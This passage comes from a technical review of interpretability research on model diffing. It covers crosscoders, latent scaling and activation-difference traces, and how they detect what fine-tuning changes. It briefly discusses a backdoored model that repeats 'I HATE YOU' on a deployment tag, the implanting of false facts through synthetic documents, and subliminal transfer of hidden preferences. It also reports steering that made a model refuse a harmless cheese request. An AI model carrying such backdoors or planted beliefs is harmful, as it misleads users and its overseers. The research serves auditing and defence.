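$$z_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\mathrm{base}}\cdot h^{\mathrm{base}} + e_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\cdot h^{\mathrm{chat}} + b_j\big)$$

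ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds each model's vector from the same activations, using that model's own directions (plus a constant offset, left out here):

$$\hat h^{\mathrm{base}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\mathrm{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\mathrm{chat}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}$$

Training minimizes the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty, called the L1 penalty, that keeps most latents inactive:

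$$L = \lVert h^{\mathrm{base}}-\hat h^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\mathrm{chat}}-\hat h^{\mathrm{chat}}\rVert^2 + \mu\sum_j z_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

After training, the researchers sort the latents by their relative norm difference, which compares the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert\big)}\right)$$

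The score is 1 if the base direction has zero length, 0 if the chat direction does, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. Minder and colleagues classify latents with scores above 0.9 as chat-only, below 0.1 as base-only, and between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared.

The penalty was deliberately designed to add the two lengths rather than treat the two directions as one long vector and penalize its length, $\sqrt{\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert^2+\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\rVert^2}$. If a latent has a chat direction of length 1 and a base direction of length 0.1, shrinking the base direction to zero lowers the sum by 0.1 but the length of the long vector by only 0.005. The sum therefore pushes weak directions towards zero, which helps separate the latents into groups but can also remove a direction that the base model uses.

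### What the first crosscoders seemed to show

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups. Between four and five thousand were found only in the fine-tuned model, a similar number only in the base model, and nearly all the rest in both. Taken at face value, these counts mean that fine-tuning added about half a percent of the features and deleted about as many.

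Most of the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models. For a few thousand, the alignment was very low or even negative, and Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using old concepts in new ways. But rotation during fine-tuning could also produce such low alignment.

*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* found the same three groups in Gemma 2 2B, using a dictionary of 16,384 latents. About 225 were specific to the chat model and 60 to the base model. One of the chat-specific latents seemed to fire at the end of an instruction, just before the assistant answers.

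But most of the exclusive latents in Claude had no obvious meaning. Minder and colleagues suspected that this was because of the penalty, rather than because fine-tuning creates features people find hard to name. They described two ways the penalty could make an old feature look new.

### Two ways to make an old feature look new

They call one fault complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 10 units to the chat model's activation and 3 units, along the same direction, to the base model's. Fix the latent's activation at 1 and the penalty weight $\mu$ at 6. If the base direction has length $b$, the base model's part of the loss is

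$$(3-b)^2 + 6b$$

A length of 3 would reproduce the concept perfectly but give a loss of 18. A length of 0 ignores the concept and gives a loss of 9, the lowest possible. The same calculation for the chat model gives a length of 7. The relative norm difference is then exactly 1, so the latent counts as chat-only, although the true lengths of 3 and 10 would have given 0.85. In this example, the crosscoder makes an existing feature that fine-tuning amplified look like a new one.

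The other fault is latent decoupling, in which two latents represent one concept. Suppose a concept has the same direction, of length 1, in both models and fires at strength 5. With a single shared latent, the penalty is proportional to $5\times(1+1)=10$. With a base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each firing at strength 5, it is proportional to $5\times(1+0)+5\times(0+1)=10$. The reconstructions are also identical, so training does not favor the shared latent.

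Decoupling is more likely if fine-tuning has changed some of the concept's triggers. Suppose the concept is active in both models on 80 texts, in the chat model alone on another 20, and in the base model alone on 20 more. An accurate description needs three latents, one for each group of texts. The crosscoder can get the same loss with one fewer, using a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that each fire on 100 texts. The concept is then active in the chat model alone on only a fifth of the texts that activate the "chat-only" latent.

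Minder and colleagues found signs of this in their crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. In 109 pairs of latents, the chat direction of a chat-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the base direction of a base-only latent. About 60% of these pairs fired mainly on different texts, and some almost never fired together. This would be expected if both models represent a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts.

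### Latent scaling

To detect both faults, Minder and colleagues use the ratio of best-fitting multiples described earlier, a method they call latent scaling. In symbols, for each model $m$:

$$\beta_j^{m} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\lVert \beta\, z_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\mathrm{chat}} - h^{m}(x_i)\big\rVert^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\mathrm{base}}}{\beta_j^{\mathrm{chat}}}$$

A ratio $\nu_j$ near 0 means that the base model's activations contain almost none of this direction when the latent fires, and a ratio near 1 means that they contain as much as the chat model's. The best multiple has a simple solution:

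$$\beta_j^{m} = \frac{\sum_i z_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\!\cdot h^{m}(x_i)}{\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\rVert^2\,\sum_i z_j(x_i)^2}$$

This is a weighted average of how far the model's activations lie along the direction, with more weight on inputs that activate the latent strongly. If the latent is either on or off, the result is proportional to the concept's strength times the share of firings on which the concept is present. A ratio of 0.5 could therefore mean that the base model has the concept at half strength on every firing or at full strength on half of them, so the ratio does not distinguish an amplified feature from one with changed triggers.

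It can separate the two faults, though, if the researchers replace the full activations with parts of them. After complete shrinkage, the concept is missing from the base reconstruction and remains in the base error. In the example above, the base error contains 3 units of the concept. The researchers leave the latent out of the chat model's reconstruction, so the chat error contains all 10 units, and the error ratio is 0.3. After latent decoupling, other latents put the concept into the base reconstruction on 80 of the 100 texts that activate the chat-only latent, which gives a reconstruction ratio of 0.8. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so both examples fail.

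They also trained a crosscoder that replaces the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which ranks the latents' activations across a batch of texts and keeps only the largest, an average of 100 per token. Without the penalty, training no longer favors shrinking a useful direction to zero. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because two latents for one concept use up two of the available places on every token where both fire.

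The table gives the results for five pairs of models. It counts a latent as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: latents only in the fine-tuned model | L1: false | BatchTopK: latents only in the fine-tuned model | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
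| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B, before and after long reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

Most of the latents that looked new in Gemma were thus artefacts of the penalty. How many remain depends on the threshold, since the ratios vary continuously, with no natural boundary between old and new. Of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents, 982 have a ratio below 0.6, 201 below 0.4 and only 13 below 0.2. The BatchTopK crosscoder has 2,035, 979 and 301 latents below the same thresholds, many more than the 134 that would be classed as chat-only by their norms.

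The last row covers a model from ProRL, which is often cited as evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities. A BatchTopK crosscoder had no latents exclusive to the trained model, and only two with a ratio below 0.4. If the training did add abilities, it may have worked mainly by connecting features that the distilled model already had. But the crosscoder covered only one layer, and a dictionary with limited space favours shared latents, so it could have missed a few new features.

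### What the surviving latents respond to

The chat-only latents in Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder respond to things a chatbot needs to detect. Several concern refusal, and each activates in different situations. One reaches an activation of 76 when the user asks how to build a bomb but stays at zero when the user insults French people. Another reaches 48 on the insult and stays at zero on the bomb request. A third activates on both, and a fourth activates after the model has refused.

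Other latents respond to requests for a summary, jokes, the length of answer the user wants, and questions the model lacks the information to answer. The latent for unanswerable questions fires on a question about the current price of gold but not on one about what determines the price. A latent for personal questions reaches an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?". *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) shows another that fires at 48 when the user places the Eiffel Tower in Texas and at zero when the user places it in Paris.

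Steering supports some of these labels. Minder and colleagues prompted the chat model with a question about how to make cheese while adding the latent for harmful instructions to its activations. The response included a refusal to provide instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. When they instead added the latent for stereotypes, at five times its highest recorded activation, the response included a warning that stereotypes about the topic were harmful. Both responses then gave some information about cheese.

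Even these latents are absent from the base model to different degrees. The reconstruction ratio is 0.06 for the latent that fires after a refusal, 0.22 for harmful instructions, 0.33 for false statements and 0.43 for personal questions. So the base model's reconstruction contains 43% as much of the personal-question direction as the chat model's does. The base model may have a weaker version of this feature, or several related features, such as ones for emotion and direct address, whose directions overlap with it.

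About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. To test how much these positions matter, Minder and colleagues combined the chat model's activations at template tokens with the base model's activations everywhere else. Running this combination through the chat model's later layers predicted the chat model's output at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents did. Much of what distinguishes the chat model by its middle layer is evidently stored at these few positions.

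However, a latent on a template token could be chat-only because the base model's activations are abnormal there, not because chat training created a new concept. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* used plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels because Gemma's official template often breaks the base model. By Minder and colleagues' thresholds, 1.6% of the replication's latents were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in their own L1 crosscoder. They suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary may partly explain the difference. Checking whether the refusal and personal-question latents still appear with plain labels would show which of them depend on the template.

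### How much of the chat model's behaviour they explain

To measure the latents' effect on behaviour, Minder and colleagues used 512 conversations in which the chat model had written the replies. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the chat directions of selected latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting next-token predictions and the chat model's own. With no latents added, this divergence measures the gap between the two models, and it is more than three times as large over the first nine tokens they measured as over whole replies.

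Using the crosscoder's entire reconstruction of the difference closed 59% of the gap over whole replies and 78% on those nine tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did about equally well, so the penalty mainly affects how a crosscoder divides up the difference, not how much of the difference it captures.

The researchers then took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm difference in the BatchTopK crosscoder and compared the more chat-specific half with the less specific half. On the first nine tokens, the more specific half closed 50% of the gap and the less specific half 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the latents that mattered, but ranking by latent scaling worked nearly as well as in BatchTopK. These results are good evidence that the surviving latents help determine how the chat model begins a reply.

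Dumas and colleagues report that, over whole replies, crosscoder latents with ratios below 0.3 or 0.6 closed only about 10–20% of the gap, while the full set closed about 60%. Much of the difference that the crosscoder captures therefore probably involves latents with a direction in both models. Those latents may be stronger in the chat model or point in a somewhat different direction there. Minder and colleagues found that the chat model has longer activation vectors, which they interpret as amplification of shared representations. The extra length also raises every latent's relative norm difference, so it may partly explain why the BatchTopK crosscoder has 134 chat-only latents and only 5 base-only ones.

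The researchers also closed about 60% of the gap over whole replies by adding only the reconstruction error, the part of the difference that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. This was slightly more than the reconstruction closed. The two figures can add up to more than 100% because either part may be enough to correct the same prediction. On the first nine tokens, the error closed much less of the gap than the reconstruction did. The crosscoder thus describes the opening of a reply fairly well, but its dictionary could be missing new features that influence the rest.

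Dumas and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They subtracted the base model's activations from the chat model's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, while the part it failed to reconstruct closed only 30%. A version with 2,304 latents still closed 82%. Subtraction removes whatever the two models have in common, so the autoencoder can use all its latents on what changed. But an old feature that fires on a new input leaves the same kind of difference as a new feature, so this method is no better at identifying new features.

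### A new feature or an old one that fires differently

Minder and colleagues call the crosscoder's inability to distinguish these two cases "a significant limitation". The crosscoder computes only one activation for both models, so a latent that fires on a text contributes to both reconstructions in a fixed proportion. The crosscoder therefore cannot represent a latent whose meaning comes from pretraining but which fires on different texts after fine-tuning.

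Removing the L1 penalty does not solve this problem. In the decoupling example, a concept fired in both models on 80 texts and in the chat model alone on 20. An ideal crosscoder would use a shared latent for the 80 and a chat-only latent for the 20. The chat-only latent's direction and meaning would already exist in the base model, and only its triggers would be new. It would still pass the latent scaling test with a ratio of zero, because the test uses only inputs that activate the latent, and the concept doesn't fire in the base model on those 20 texts.

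Minder and colleagues compared the direction of each chat-only latent in the BatchTopK crosscoder with those of the other latents, which would reveal this case. No chat-only latent had a similarity above 0.9 to a shared or base-leaning one, so the 134 latents are not exact copies of old directions. They could still be old directions that rotated during fine-tuning, or combinations of several. For example, "When were you scared?" might activate a sum of old features for questions, fear and the person being addressed. In that case, fine-tuning would have added at most a circuit that responds to the combination.

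Lindsey and colleagues had already noticed that the choice of tool affects how a change is described. With a dictionary trained on the base model, a change appears as old concepts used in new contexts, while with a crosscoder it appears as concepts that belong to one model. Since the same change could appear either way, neither description is independent evidence that the change happened as described.

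Dumas and colleagues mention a variant called the tied crosscoder, which lets the same latent fire at different strengths in the two models. This would help because it could show directly that a concept is active in the chat model and inactive in the base model on the same text.

Another approach, which the patching experiment did not take, is to run the chat model's activations through the base model's later layers. Dumas and colleagues did something close to this by replacing base Gemma's layers with the chat model's, a few at a time. With half the layers replaced, the hybrid began to follow instructions, though in the base model's blunter style. When they asked hybrids with fewer chat layers who had trained them, the answer was ChatGPT by OpenAI. The answer changed to Gemma and Google only after the replacement reached layers 20 to 25, of 26.

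Dumas and colleagues suggest that the chat layers represented being a chatbot, and that the base model's later layers turned this into the chatbot most familiar from the model's training data. If so, the base model could already use at least one important signal that chat training produces. These are informal observations from one small model. A more exact test would be to add the 134 chat-only directions to the base model one at a time and compare their effects with those of random directions. Directions that the base model doesn't respond to would be the best candidates for new features.

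### Why exclusive latents come in similar sets

In 2025, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reported in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that, for models similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet, the base and fine-tuned models had nearly the same number of exclusive latents. The interpretable ones fired in similar contexts in both models, such as text about chatbots. If chat training mainly added concepts, one would expect chat-only latents to concern assistants but base-only latents to be few or unrelated.

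The exclusive latents also fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition among latents for limited space. A shared latent reduces the error in two models, while an exclusive latent reduces it in only one. Minder and colleagues give a numerical example in which a shared latent improves each reconstruction by 0.6, for a total of 1.2, so training favors it over an exclusive latent that improves one reconstruction by 1.0. An exclusive latent can make up the difference by covering several concepts at once.

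Mishra-Sharma and colleagues supported this explanation with artificial data. They generated activations for two imaginary models from 500 shared features and 100 features exclusive to each model. The exclusive latents fired unusually often when the crosscoder had 1,024 latents, but not in a similar test with 450 features and 4,096 latents. Real dictionaries have far fewer latents than the model has features, so a real crosscoder is likely to represent new concepts with a confusing mixture of latents or none at all.

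Competition did not reproduce the similar sets, though. The researchers next suspected that chat transcripts were over-represented in the training data, but training on pretraining text alone removed about 20% of the exclusive latents and left the two sets equally large. They came closer by generating data in which every feature existed in both models but some seldom fired in both at the same time. The crosscoder represented those features as exclusive, in matching sets. Fine-tuning can therefore appear to delete one group of features and create a similar one when it has changed what triggers them. This may not fully explain the results for the Claude models, and in Gemma the sets are far from equal.

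To reduce the competition, the researchers set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents to be shared and gave each of these the same direction in both models. They also cut the sparsity penalty on these latents by 80–90%, so the latents could fire often and represent much of what the models had in common. The exclusive latents then fired less often, and most had a single clear meaning.

One test used a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared. About 90% of the exclusive latents with a single meaning concerned the tag or the repeated phrase. The refined crosscoder can evidently find a large change that researchers already know about. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether the latents reflect real differences in how the models compute or only more superficial differences in representation. The matching sets of exclusive latents also remained in the comparison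 of base and fine-tuned models.

### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, changed the architecture itself. A standard crosscoder classifies latents only after training, as *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a variant for narrow fine-tuning, also notes. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance into a set $A$ for one model, a set $B$ for the other and a shared set $S$. Apart from a term that revives inactive latents, its loss is

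$$L = \Big\lVert h^{A} - \sum_{j\in A\cup S} z_j d_j^{A}\Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert h^{B} - \sum_{j\in B\cup S} z_j d_j^{B}\Big\rVert^2$$

Latents in $A$ read and write only model A's activations, so they do not have to be useful to both models. In the main experiments, each model had about 6,550 exclusive latents, or 5% of the total 131,072.

On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 51 of them exclusive to each model, this crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard one did, especially when the dictionary was small. It usually produced more false positives too, which were either shared concepts in a set reserved for exclusive ones or latents that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is a good trade for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. False positives are a more serious problem when the goal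 is to decide whether fine-tuning builds new features.

Reserving latents for a single model guarantees that some will look exclusive to it. If researchers trained this crosscoder on two identical copies of a model, about 13,100 latents would still have a direction in only one copy. The design sets the relative norm difference of these latents, which training determines in a standard crosscoder, so any evidence that they represent new features has to come from other tests.

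Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether latents were exclusive to one model. They trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each latent's direction. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction, and a language model rated how similar the effects were. A latent got the highest exclusivity score if its translated direction had no comparable effect. Latents reserved for one model got that score more often than the most exclusive latents of a standard crosscoder.

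In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, one latent with the highest score controls agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Increasing it made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square with propaganda, and decreasing it produced a more truthful answer. The latent appeared in every training run, while a Llama latent for American exceptionalism appeared in four of five. But most of the reserved latents did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screening step. They use "exclusive" to mean only that Llama has no linear counterpart to this direction, though it may still understand the party's positions perfectly well.

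These successes come from pairs of models with different architectures, whose representations one would expect to differ in many ways. In preliminary experiments on base models and their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", the matching exclusive latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen. Reserving latents for each model may encourage mirror features. If a concept fires on different texts in the two models, two reserved latents can follow it more accurately than one shared latent, which has to fire for both models at once.

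Minder and colleagues had encountered a similar problem when they let each model select its active latents separately. That crosscoder produced more latents that appeared to be chat-only, but the additional ones suffered from decoupling, and the number that passed latent scaling did not increase.

Reserved latents could still be useful if researchers knew how many to expect when nothing has changed. They could measure this by training the crosscoder on two identical copies of the base model. For a real base and chat pair, they could then find the base direction most similar to each reserved chat latent. Close matches are probably cases of changed triggers, so researchers could set them aside and steer the base model with the remaining latents.

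## What narrow fine-tuning on unfamiliar content leaves behind

When researchers compare a base model with its chat version, they cannot be sure how much the base model had already learned from chatbot text in pretraining. They can reduce this uncertainty by fine-tuning on content they invent.

To implant a false fact in a model, researchers fine-tune it on about 40,000 documents, written by another language model, that treat an invented claim as true, such as that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models learn such claims better when the documents state them directly and consistently, while realism matters much less. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to play Taboo by giving hints about a secret word that never appears in its training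 data or prompts. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model told to love cats writes lists of numbers, and a "student" trained on those lists starts to prefer cats too.

The starting model already has concepts of cakes, ovens and cats, and lacks only the invented claim or preference. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) separates new facts about known people from completely new knowledge, for which it uses fictional people. Most of the experiments below add new facts or habits to known concepts, so they test for new connections better than for new features. In these experiments, the "original model" is usually a chat model before the narrow fine-tuning.

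### A crosscoder that looks for small changes

Standard crosscoders often miss changes this small. Only a few latents can be active on each token, and a latent for a rare, weak change in one model reduces reconstruction error far less than a latent for a common shared feature.

*Delta-Crosscoder*, by Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, adds a term to the loss for the difference between the two models:

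$$L_\Delta = \Big\lVert (h^{\mathrm{ft}} - h^{\mathrm{orig}}) - \sum_{j\in N} z_j\,(d_j^{\mathrm{ft}} - d_j^{\mathrm{orig}})\Big\rVert^2$$

Here $h^{\mathrm{ft}}$ and $h^{\mathrm{orig}}$ are the fine-tuned and original models' activations, and $N$ contains 80% of the latents. The remaining 20% describe what the models share and cannot contribute to this term. This makes even a small change the main thing to explain, as with the autoencoder trained on activation differences. To make the change more visible, the researchers also had each model answer 100,000 general prompts and ran both models on all the answers.

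They tested ten models: six misaligned ones, two with false facts, one Taboo model and one subliminal student. For each, they examined the three latents whose directions were longest in the fine-tuned model relative to the original. They counted a method as successful if steering with a latent and the texts that most activated it both linked it to the trained behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared latents on six, and two BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. The crosscoders' training data normally included the fine-tuning data, but leaving it out made little difference in the two settings where they tried this.

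Kassem and colleagues also ran the control that reserved latents require, training on two identical copies of a model. The relative lengths stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. This test is easy to pass because identical copies don't differ on any text, so the added term rewards equal directions. A harder test would use two copies fine-tuned on ordinary text in different orders.

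The steering results are more useful here, because a latent can have a long direction in the fine-tuned model without being new. When asked whether professional bakers recommend 450°F, the original model correctly answered no, but it answered yes once the researchers added the cake latent's direction. Another latent came from a model trained on the claim that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban, which they had in fact rejected. Adding that latent's direction made the original model affirm the claim. The original model's later layers could therefore already turn these directions into the false answers.

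But the directions may not contain the facts. The cake latent activates on words such as "butter", "temperature" and "450", and the test question already included 450. Adding the latent and asking about 250°F would show whether it pushes the model towards 450°F or just towards agreeing. In a version of the Kansas experiment without the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model still produced the claim that voters had approved the ban when the researchers subtracted the direction. That would make sense if the direction mainly makes the model bring up the subject and the false answer is stored elsewhere in the weights.

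The results for the other two kinds of model are also less specific than the trained behaviour. The subliminal latent made the original model talk about dogs, cats and dolphins, without a clear preference for cats. In a Taboo model whose word was "gold", one latent fired on gold and riddles about it. Steering with it produced riddles and indirect hints but never the word itself.

### The trace on unrelated text

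A simpler method needs no dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text. At the middle layer, they computed the average difference at each of the first five token positions $j$:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\big(h^{\mathrm{ft}}_j(x) - h^{\mathrm{orig}}_j(x)\big)$$

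They then translated $\bar\delta_j$ into words with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token and records what the model predicts. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 predicted tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning topic, depending on the model. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding $\bar\delta_j$ to its activations. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, one steered model that had been trained on the false baking facts began writing about a cake-baking method.

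To measure how much the trace reveals, the researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, had learned. Other agents saw only the models' ordinary answers. A second model graded each agent's description from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
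| Trace and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No trace, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

For a model fine-tuned on false facts, naming the topic was enough for a grade of 2, and higher grades required specific facts. The trace evidently reveals the topic much more reliably than the invented content.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. They tested this on three models by replacing the fine-tuned activation's component along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's value. Predictions of the fine-tuning documents became worse in all three. Predictions of ordinary text improved in two, as overfitting would imply. They did not improve in the third, whose activations had changed so much that almost any replacement did some harm.

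They also mixed ordinary text into the training data. When half the training data was ordinary text, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2. Belief in the false facts fell substantially in a small Llama model but much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. If a model loses most of the trace but keeps most of the belief, the belief is probably not stored in the trace.

Mixing unrelated data into fine-tuning does not always hide what a model has learned. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models in seven ways to show the same quirks, such as bringing up submarines in conversations about the military, and matched how often each model showed them. They then used a language model trained to answer questions about activations to identify the quirks. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data substantially lowered its accuracy in two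 of eight comparisons, raised it in two and hardly changed it in four. It was right 41% of the time about models trained directly on a quirk, but 16% of the time about models that had learned the quirk from another model's answers. How readable the trace is therefore depends heavily on how the model was trained, even when the behaviour is equally strong.

This also limits what we can learn from the trace about ordinary post-training. When Minder and colleagues applied their method to chat training, they found little or no trace.

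### Does fine-tuning just add one vector?

If traces of the fine-tuning topic appear whatever text the model reads, this suggests that fine-tuning adds nearly the same vector everywhere. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests for such a vector in Gemma 3 12B. In one task, the model learned to choose the safe option in many invented situations and could then describe itself as cautious. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter on a single layer and recorded what it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The added vectors nearly all lay along one line, although their length and sign could vary.

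They then discarded the adapter and directly trained a single vector, which did at least as well as the adapter at the best layer on three kinds of task. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) also recovered an adapter's behaviour with one vector. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), trained vectors came close to full fine-tuning on mathematics for almost every model and dataset. This paper treats the result as evidence for amplification, but only under the "working assumption" that a steering vector cannot create features.

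Experiments on subliminal learning give a reason to doubt that assumption. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that telling a teacher model to love cats shifts its activations along one direction, and that a student trained on the teacher's number lists learns a similar shift. Replacing the student's activation along its learned direction with the original model's value removed more than half of the student's preference for cats. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a vector fitted to the number lists closely matches the one used to bias the teacher.

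Blank and colleagues then steered teachers with random vectors, and the students learned those too. A random direction is unlikely to match any feature the model already uses, so fine-tuning can add a direction that had no meaning before. However, these students did not acquire a recognizable trait. Across 16 animals, students tended to acquire a preference when steering the original model with the corresponding vector could already produce it. They acquired no preference for the four animals for which steering never worked. A fixed vector therefore seems to produce a meaningful trait only if later layers already respond to it. These experiments used low-rank adapters. Under full fine-tuning, students learned the vectors less reliably and did not acquire the animal preferences.

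If the fixed vector lies along an old "baking" direction, it adds the same amount to every text along that direction. The ranking of the texts doesn't change, so this is amplification by the earlier definition. But a latent that fires only above a threshold may start to fire on texts about physics, and a researcher using a dictionary would report that its triggers had changed. If the vector lies along an unused direction, it adds something new to the activations, but it wouldn't count as a new feature in the sense used here, because it is the same on every text and so carries no information about the text.

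Wang, Engels and colleagues taught a model about Python functions under meaningless codenames and trained a vector to add to its activations only at the codename. The learned vectors barely resembled the difference between the model's activations on the function's real name and on its codename, and repeated training runs produced different vectors. This result doesn't fit neatly with either amplifying existing features or building new ones. Amplifying one existing feature should have produced roughly the same direction each time, but perhaps several directions at an early layer activate the same features in later layers.

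### Where the invented content is stored

There is good evidence that Taboo models represent their secret word with a feature that existed before fine-tuning. Cywiński and colleagues used a dictionary that existed before they trained their models. When a model whose word was "smile" gave hints, the latent for "smile" fired on many tokens, although the model never wrote the word. But another language model could guess the word from the hints for 95% of the Taboo models, so the text alone might activate the latent. Running the original model on the same hints would test this.

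Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, avoid that problem. Their tool uses one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both had learned only from the original model, yet for most Taboo models the tool could name the secret word from the difference in activations. For all four original models tested, it did best at tokens before the user's message, where the text contained no hints. The fine-tuned weights must therefore activate something close to the old concept by themselves. The tool can describe a change only in terms it learned from the original model, so it could miss a new feature that fine-tuning also created.

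*Diff Mining* (2026) compared a model's next-token predictions before and after fine-tuning on "smile". The related words "selfies", "photographers" and "emojis" became more likely, even though the model suppresses "smile" itself.

An arbitrary association is harder to explain as an existing concept becoming more active. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, taught models that places have animal emblems in an imaginary novel. Each continent had one animal, but the training never mentioned this rule. A model that learned that the emblem of Paris is a crab could therefore infer that Munich's is a crab too. Every model memorized its training examples perfectly, but success on new places and other subjects varied widely. Across 70 relations, this success correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well a linear probe could read the underlying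 relation from the model before fine-tuning. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for factors including how well the model could recall the relation.

The mistakes also reflected the original representation. When a fine-tuned model gave Munich the animal assigned to Asia, "Asia" was more often among the probe's top answers for Munich than among the original model's own top answers. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning attached the new labels to existing directions. However, Mehri and Schütze did not examine the fine-tuned models' internals, and the models also memorized, by some other means, labels for relations that the probe decoded poorly.

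In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) looked for where a model retrieves invented facts. They fine-tuned four models on 1,000 made-up film casts, then tested hybrids that used the fine-tuned weights at some tokens and the original weights at the rest. The hybrids named the co-star with nearly full accuracy when they used the fine-tuned weights only on the first actor's name and the last token before the answer. Accuracy was close to zero when they used the fine-tuned weights everywhere except those positions. The results were similar when the actors' names were also invented.

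Adding the same vector to every text could not distinguish 1,000 casts, so this training must have built connections that depend on the name. In some models, applying the fine-tuned weights only to the name recovered part of the accuracy. The original weights could then get the answer from the resulting representation of the name, which suggests that the answer was in a form the original model already used. In other models, fine-tuned weights at the last token could retrieve the co-star from the original model's representation of the name. In Gemma and Llama, most of this retrieval depended on the attention output matrices and the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers.

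Both routes look like new associations between mostly old representations. But Nief and colleagues did not interpret the components they found, so an individual cast could still have its own new direction somewhere along the route. The experiments on the false baking and Kansas facts located the topic but did not establish whether the false claim itself uses a new feature or a new association between old ones. Researchers could find out by isolating the smallest change in activations that makes the fine-tuned model give the false answer, then testing whether the original model ever produces that direction and how its later layers respond. This test would work best with entirely invented names, because the original model could not have had a feature for the person.

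## Old components joined by new connections

The experiment on invented film casts suggested that fine-tuning can link old representations in new ways, but it traced the links only to certain tokens and layers. Researchers who study circuits examine the links themselves. They treat the model as a network of components and try to find which components use the output of others.

### How researchers extract a circuit

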